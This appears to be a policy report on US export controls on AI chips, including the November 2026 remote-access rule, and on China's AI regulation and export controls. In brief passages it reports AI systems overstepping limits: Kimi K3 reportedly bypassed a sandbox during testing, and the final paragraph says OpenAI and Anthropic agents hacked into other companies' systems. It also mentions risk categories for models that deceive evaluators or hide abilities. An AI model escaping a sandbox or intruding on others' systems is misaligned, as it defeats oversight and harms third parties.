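The controls apply to companies that make or sell chips or run data centres. They do not require developers to test their models or prepare for accidents, so they are not safety rules for frontier developers. They may still affect the AI race more than safety laws have so far, because a developer without enough chips cannot train a large model, even if its own government imposes few rules.

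### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and handles licence applications. The rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the customer. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the sale, and a person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

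BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the formula is

TPP = 2 × M × B

where M is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and B is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains a model. The formula counts the multiplication and the addition separately, hence the two. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

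2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts for twice as much, so its TPP is the same. TPP measures a chip's speed, whereas the AI Act and California's law count the total compute used to train a model. TPP also doesn't include memory, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though its larger and faster memory makes it better at running large models.

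The controls cover data centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones. At first they covered only chips that could also exchange data with one another very quickly, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the rule dropped the connection speed test and added a performance density test, so that buyers could not get round the limit by using more, smaller chips.

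The strictest controls apply to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Under the 2023 rule, BIS would normally refuse a licence for these destinations and grant one for about 20 others, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. If a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country, the seller needs a licence wherever the chips go. BIS confirmed this in June, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). Sales to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore need a licence, as sales to Alibaba itself do.

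Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so a rule limited to shipments from the United States would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. A chip also stays under US rules after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026). A Taiwanese firm that sells such a server to a Chinese company in Malaysia needs a US licence, even though the sale involves no American company.

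Finally, the Entity List names foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply, even with many goods that others can buy freely. BIS can add a company much faster than it can write a new rule. But the list covers only the organisations it names, so a listed company can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS suspended that change six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a notice extending it. Washington can give up a security measure like this in a tariff dispute, so it is less predictable than a statute.

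### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the H200 licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025, would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to exports to every country. It would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that 18 allies would have been exempt and that many other countries would have had a national cap. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per customer each year, would not have needed a licence.

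Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one.

In the meantime the administration relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The revision also requires that a sale not take factory capacity away from American customers, that the buyer have adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips to verify their performance.

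By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Lau and colleagues report that Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000, and that the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. Deliveries had not begun by 11 May, so the 880,000 figure does not measure what China received. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, but that it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October.

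### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the customer receives only the results of a computation, while the hardware stays where it is.

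BIS released its answer on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means that it took effect, three days later, before the public could comment. The comment period ends on 19 January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined rating of all the chips that those companies can use. For H100s,

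12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so 757 stay just below the limit and 758 exceed it. With newer chips a data centre reaches the limit much sooner, as National Law Review's figures show.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The European Commission's hardware formula converts the limit into training compute. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is just short of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and reaching California's threshold would take more than ten years. The limit therefore seriously hinders training a very large model on rented chips, but it allows training smaller ones and running finished models for customers.

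**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over linked sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", including over digital links, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train a single model on all 1,400, because connecting the sites for that purpose could make them count as linked. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the limit as covering the combined access of all restricted companies at a site, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed it.

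**Customer checks.** A chip supplier must obtain its data centre customer's checks on who rents the computing power and who owns or controls those renters. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Indirect access also counts. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this includes access through a customer that trains or provides models for a Chinese company, so a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners could bring a data centre over the limit.

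**Changes of use and the 90-day deadline.** The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer and the operator needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or face "future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained what happens if an operator applies in time but is still waiting for an answer at the deadline. BIS has also not specified how it will decide applications, beyond promising to review them case by case.

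If the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS, the limit does not apply to computing power for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products in an online shop or videos in a feed. This exemption helps Chinese retailers and social media companies, which rent large amounts of computing power. It does not cover systems that generate new content, such as chatbots.

In addition to the limit on remote access, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users unusually high there. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips and their recipients. The exemption covers only this licence, and WilmerHale notes that American-owned data centres must still respect the 12-million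 limit.

National Law Review points out that a Chinese company can still rent chips in a Virginia data centre without the supplier or the operator needing a licence under this rule, because the chips have never left the United States. American authorities can at least inspect such a data centre and question its operator, which they cannot easily do in Malaysia.

BIS also claims that part of the restriction is not new. An older control requires a licence for chips supplied on behalf of a Chinese company, and BIS now interprets this to cover chips in a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. It urges companies that have broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable", with good reason, because operators had two published opinions that renting out computing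 power was not an export.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre with 2,000 H100s, all imported before the rule took effect, and a Chinese AI developer wants to rent 500 of them. Those 500 chips have an aggregate TPP of 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000, about two-thirds of the limit. The developer would use a quarter of the data centre's computing power, so BIS's older 50 percent test does not apply either. The Malaysian company can rent out the chips without a licence.

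If the data centre had only 900 H100s, the same 500 would make up 56 percent of its capacity. On BIS's interpretation, the chips would have needed a licence, even though the customer is well below the 12-million limit. The operator would also exceed the limit if it rented 300 H100s to another Chinese company at a linked site in Indonesia, because the combined 800 chips come to 12.7 million.

If the developer wants 1,000 H100s, the operator needs a licence before providing them, because their aggregate TPP is 15,832,000, about a third above the limit. If the operator had already been renting out 1,000 before 19 November, it could continue but would need a licence by 17 February.

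The answer changes again if the operator has to buy the chips first.

| | 500 H100s for the Chinese developer | 1,000 H100s for the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate TPP | 7,916,000 | 15,832,000 |
| Remote access | No licence under the 12-million limit | Licence needed |
| Importing new chips, Malaysian owner | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Importing new chips, US-headquartered owner | No destination licence if the supplier reports monthly | Licence needed for remote access only |

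The Malaysian company would need a licence to import new H100s even if it served only local hospitals, while an American competitor in the same business park would not need one. This gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in all five countries.

BIS has no inspectors with the power to enter the data centre, so it depends on the supplier's checks. It can punish the operator by cutting off future supplies. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia has begun to collect its own information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

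### Evidence on what the controls have done

The remote-access rule is too new to have produced results, so the evidence concerns the earlier controls. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China could get a quarter of its AI computing power through remote access by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The estimate suggests that the ban on sales was working, because Chinese companies would have less reason to send so much work abroad if they could buy the chips at home. It also shows how much computing power they could obtain despite the ban.

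Some of the chips may also have reached China itself. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, roughly a year later, which shows that strict controls can be weakly enforced. As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on the smuggling allegations.

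There is less evidence about specific models. Will DePue, a former researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China and which are one generation newer than the H200. If this is true, the controls did not keep those chips from four of China's leading developers. That would not prove that anyone broke the law, because the developers could have rented the chips abroad when BIS still appeared to allow it.

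China's own chips are a partial substitute for American ones. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and to finish the project in 2027. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 880,000 chips, more than four times Kessler's figure, and many of them were probably better than Huawei's.

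### Whether the controls slow China or make it self-reliant

The argument for the controls is that they limit what Chinese AI developers can do by making chips scarce. Developers need chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and a company with fewer chips has to do less of each. China's factories cannot yet replace the chips the country would otherwise buy, partly because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips. Even imperfect controls hinder Chinese companies, since smugglers charge a premium and companies that rent chips abroad can lose access when the rules change, as many may in February.

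Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that the United States would benefit from selling China more chips. His strongest argument concerns software. Most large Chinese technology companies still train their models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Rewriting their code for Huawei's chips is slow and expensive, so they have little reason to switch while they can buy from Nvidia. Once they switch, they may not come back, and Huawei will have the revenue and experienced users that Nvidia lost. DeepSeek's plan for V5 fits this argument.

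However, China's leaders wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022 and would probably have paid for one without the controls. The controls changed demand by giving Chinese developers a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have rejected. The controls therefore probably both slow China now and help Huawei later. How much weight to give each effect depends on when the most important advances in AI will come. Someone who expects them within two or three years will value a delay now, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades will worry more about losing the Chinese market.

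The progress of Chinese models does not settle whether export controls work. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was widely seen as narrowing the gap between freely downloadable models and the best closed ones. Critics can cite it as proof that the controls failed, but if DePue is right, Moonshot used American chips that the controls should have kept from it, which suggests that the chips matter and that enforcement was poor. Efficient training also makes any limit on computing power less effective, as Anthropic's recent Claude models show.

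US policy on chip sales and rentals has also been inconsistent. If all 880,000 approved chips had the H200's rating, they would provide more than 1,100 times the computing power that a foreign data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The administration can argue that it vets each buyer and withholds the newest chips. It is harder to explain why a Chinese company that might get a licence to own 150,000 H200s should need another licence to rent 800 in Malaysia.

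### Who controls the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is part of the Commerce Department, but its press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The Commerce Department had faced criticism for its handling of Megaspeed, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

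The department may also have doubted its legal power to write the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill by a large majority in January, but it has not become law. The operator of a foreign data centre could therefore argue that BIS may control the movement of a chip but not the sale of computing time on it. The operator might struggle to bring that argument before a judge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court.

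Congress may settle the question in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add three chip bills to it, and that he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict remote access to advanced chips |
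| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, after talks with allies |

Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, and both chambers still had to pass it. A version of the AI Overwatch Act that circulated in November would have made the ban permanent, according to Lau and colleagues. The ban Eastland describes starts one generation above the H200, so the administration could still license H200s. The provisions on remote access could matter more, because they would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later president to repeal.

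Trump could veto the defence bill, but he wants the military spending in it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything Congress attaches to the bill.

Nvidia defeated a similar measure a year earlier. The Gain AI Act would have given American customers the chance to buy AI chips before they went to China. Nvidia led the lobbying that removed it from the 2025 defence bill, with support from the White House.

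The industry's technical objections have also weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the bill's tracking mechanisms "untested, and potentially infeasible". On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can locate its chips for US government audits. A smuggler might still disable or deceive the software, but if a chip stopped reporting its location, Nvidia would at least know where to start investigating.

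Other governments have no vote on US export controls. Companies in Israel that design advanced chips can no longer qualify as "authorized" designers and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule requires foreign factories to get a licence before they deliver advanced chips to a designer that is neither authorized nor individually approved. By contrast, BIS will normally approve the United Arab Emirates' licence applications, and some named companies there need no licence.

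The Match Act would put the most pressure on allies. American officials would first negotiate with governments such as those of the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines, and then impose controls on those companies directly. The Dutch manufacturer ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. The company has so far won one change to the bill, which concerns machines it has already sold there. An earlier draft would have barred its engineers from servicing restricted machines, but the current one would allow this with American permission.

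In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China now has its own export controls that it can use to respond.

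## China's rules for AI developers and its own export controls

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need official clearance before they can offer a chatbot to the public in China. Neither the EU nor any US state requires this. But the clearance mostly concerns a model's output, and China has few binding rules about what its most capable models can do. Developers' duties come from separate regulations, standards, and broader laws on cybersecurity and data, rather than from a single AI law like the EU's.

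### Filing a model before launch

China's main regulation for AI developers is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Companies must assess the security of any generative AI service that is open to the public and could influence public opinion, and must file the service with the government. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online content.

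A filing usually goes through four steps:

1. The developer tests its own model, or hires an outside assessor, and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's office in its province, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and puts its own questions to the model.
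4. The national CAC reviews the case, may test the model again, and issues a filing number, which the developer must display.

The tests follow a standard from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials use it to judge filings. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values" (including inciting subversion of the state and promoting terrorism), discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

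The developer must test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. A model that refuses anything political could pass that test, so the developer must also test it on a sample of legitimate questions, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. Staff must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

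A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model has the lighter duty of registering the app with the provincial office. Many companies wrongly believe the model's filing covers them, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), a report on inspections by the Ministry of Public Security.

China's police ministry calls "filing" an admission procedure, so it involves more than notifying the government. Filing can also delay a release. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after officials had cleared it. The delay had little to do with catastrophic risk.

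The Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally for months without a filing. California at least requires large developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state.

### Labelling and the amended Cybersecurity Law

Since September 2025, AI services have also had to label what they generate. Text, images, audio and video that could mislead people need a label that users can see or hear. The file's metadata must identify the content as AI-generated and name the service that produced it. Social media platforms have to check this metadata and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, AI-generated. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for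 at least six months.

The Cybersecurity Law has mentioned AI since an amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research, computing infrastructure and ethical rules, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no specific duty on developers, and the amendment's higher fines matter more to them. A company that neglects its network security duties can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are especially severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. This maximum is close to California's and far below the EU's.

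Network operators must also report serious cybersecurity incidents. Under measures from 2025, most companies have four hours to report a major incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days, but the reports go only to the authorities (Alex Colville, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*). The measures apply mainly to the operator of the damaged network, so it is less clear what a developer must report if its AI agent damages someone else's network.

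Colville also reports that developers can publish little on their own. One developer, Z.ai, published a list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model and said that all of them were already public. It later removed the list, and now says on its website that future findings will appear in state databases.

### How far the rules address severe risks

A 90 percent pass rate may be reasonable for offensive or inaccurate answers, but it would be a poor standard for biological weapons, where even one useful answer could be too many. None of the 31 risks involves a model that deceives its testers or escapes its developer's control.

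The police ministry's inspections in 2026 found that most companies put their safety resources into making models "say fewer wrong things" and could not verifiably control what happened to the models' outputs and data, according to IT之家. More than 60 percent of the companies had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data, and over 200 AI services had not completed a mandatory cybersecurity grading. The ministry warned that a filing is not proof of safety.

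TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers severe risks. The latest version includes models that take over computer resources without permission, deceive evaluators or hide their abilities. But it imposes no duties that depend on a model's capabilities, the research firm SemiAnalysis found, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by the day of launch. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The companies may have run more tests privately, and the firm gave no comparable figure for American developers.

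China's rules therefore only partly rebut the claim that frontier AI is unregulated. They are binding, officials check compliance before launch, and the government can suspend a service that breaks them. But unlike the AI Act and California's law, they impose no specific duty to reduce catastrophic risk.

### Policy, drafts and reported talks

Chinese officials have become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five kinds of AI risk at a press conference (Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026)). Wang urged particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing, and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The warning applies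 to Chinese models too, since researchers said Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August.

In May the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Policies like this guide officials and companies but usually carry no penalties of their own. A mandatory national standard on agent safety would be stronger, and The Standard reports that China has begun drafting one. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group, says it would be the world's first. The authorities are also building a benchmark for testing models, though the stated concerns are more ordinary, such as data leaks and false answers (Chen (2026), in *China works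 on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

The proposals discussed with laboratories are further from becoming law. In July Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026)). In a later commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write that the government sent officials to laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Restricting foreign access would keep technology in China, while limiting releases could also keep dangerous models from the Chinese public. As far as is publicly known, neither proposal has led to a rule that stops a release on safety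 grounds.

Lee and Hedlin also describe a voluntary scheme that Z.ai and Concordia AI are preparing. Developers would publish "green" models in full and release "yellow" ones in stages, with access for vetted researchers. They would hold back "red" ones until a review was complete. The scheme would matter most for open models.

### Ministries, provinces and cities

No single Chinese agency is responsible for AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles filings and content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry, the National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy, and the science ministry has some authority over research. The police inspect companies' security, and the Ministry of Commerce controls exports.

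Lee and Hedlin argue that this leaves a gap between authority and expertise. The government has great authority over technology companies, but some agencies cannot evaluate a frontier model. Many of the best specialists work at private institutes, which have no right to demand access to a model or its internal logs. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal right to demand access.

Provinces do much of the daily work. Their CAC offices receive filings and register apps, and local police conducted the 2026 inspections. Cities mostly promote the industry. Shanghai and Shenzhen have had AI promotion regulations since 2022, and several cities give companies vouchers for cheap computing power. Local governments thus have a financial interest in the success of companies that local officials also supervise. Beijing's final review of filings limits how much a province can favour its own developers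 there, but app registration stays at the provincial level.

### Controls on minerals

China's strongest influence over foreign AI companies comes from raw materials. It dominates the refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October 2025 it extended the controls to more rare earths, related technology and products containing even traces of certain rare earths, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025).

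One of the October measures, Announcement 61, copied the American method of regulating trade between other countries. It would require a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to export listed goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A German supplier could therefore have needed Beijing's permission to sell a $10,000 part containing $10 worth of Chinese rare earths to a chip factory in Taiwan. The Ministry of Commerce would decide case by case on applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

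China suspended these measures in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States, before the rule on foreign-made goods was due to take effect. Nobody knows how well China could have enforced it. Chinese inspectors cannot easily measure traces of metal in a German factory, but China could refuse future supplies to a company it suspected of breaking the rule, much as US officials can cut off chips to a foreign data centre.

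The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the October measures are suspended until 10 January 2027, when the truce also ends. China has also suspended a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China had not eliminated its export controls, since general licensing and a ban on sales to US military users remain.

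| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 controls, including those on foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to US military users | In force |
| Registration before exporting certain AI technologies | In force since 16 October 2026 |
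| Bans and licences for the same AI technologies | Draft |

### Pressure not to buy American chips

The United States limits which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Beijing has discouraged them from buying some that are still available. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Later that year, the press reported that officials had told large technology companies to stop ordering certain Nvidia chips. As far as is publicly known, no published law forbids private Chinese companies to buy them. The informal pressure still works because these companies need the government's goodwill for filings, contracts and licences.

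It may also help explain why none of the chips the US government had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May 2026. If so, American export figures reflect both countries' policies.

### AI technology leaving China

China has long kept a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added certain algorithms in 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

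The draft covers a large model's core technology, which includes its weights, source code and training methods, if the model meets any one of several conditions. These include training compute of at least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, and a place among the world's leading models. China would use the compute threshold to decide which models need permission for export, whereas California uses almost the same figure to decide which models need safety measures.

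Training data can also bring a model under the controls, even if the data never leaves China. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category. It would require a licence to export models trained on "important data", a broader category covering information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. There is an exception if such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the total and the developer meets other safety conditions.

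How the rules would treat a model above the size threshold would depend largely on how the foreign customer gets it. The table summarises the ministry's answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How the customer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app or over the internet from the developer's servers | Not a technology export |
| On a foreign cloud that the developer owns | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
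| As weights installed on the customer's own servers | Export that needs a licence |
| By downloading weights the developer has released openly | Automatic licence for the release; no control once the weights are public |

The draft is therefore narrower than the restrictions on foreign access that officials reportedly discussed in July. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, but its weights are already public, so the draft would not affect them. An automatic licence for a new open model would be mostly a formality, but the government would learn of the release beforehand, and a later rule could make the licence harder to get.

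The ministry says the list targets no particular country and will keep AI under human control. Some entries fit that aim, such as the proposed ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code. The 2-trillion-parameter threshold fits it less well, because size alone does not make a model dangerous. The threshold could also become outdated quickly, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors sees the draft as a sign that Beijing will protect industries where it has a growing advantage, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

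The comment period ended on 15 November, and the draft is not yet binding. But since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any of the listed technologies, even under contracts already under way. They must declare the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

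China also wants a larger part in writing international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will be based. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The published summary contains no duties for AI developers. Like many treaties, the agreement probably needs to be ratified before it takes effect.

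The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Belarus and Serbia, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. The Ministry of Commerce has promised easier export terms for technology that members need for joint projects and training. For a country with few AI companies of its own, these terms could be a better reason to join than any common safety rule.

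The list of signatories is the main evidence of how other governments reacted. Brazil and Indonesia, two large democracies with close ties to the West, joined. None of the European signatories that Arab48 names belongs to the EU. The United States did not join, so the new organisation has no authority over most frontier AI companies. The US government had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai, which gave the organisation some legitimacy but did not make it part of the United Nations.

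## The White House accord and voluntary testing

The US federal government has no procedure for clearing frontier models before release, as China's government does for chatbots, and relies largely on promises from the companies that build them. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

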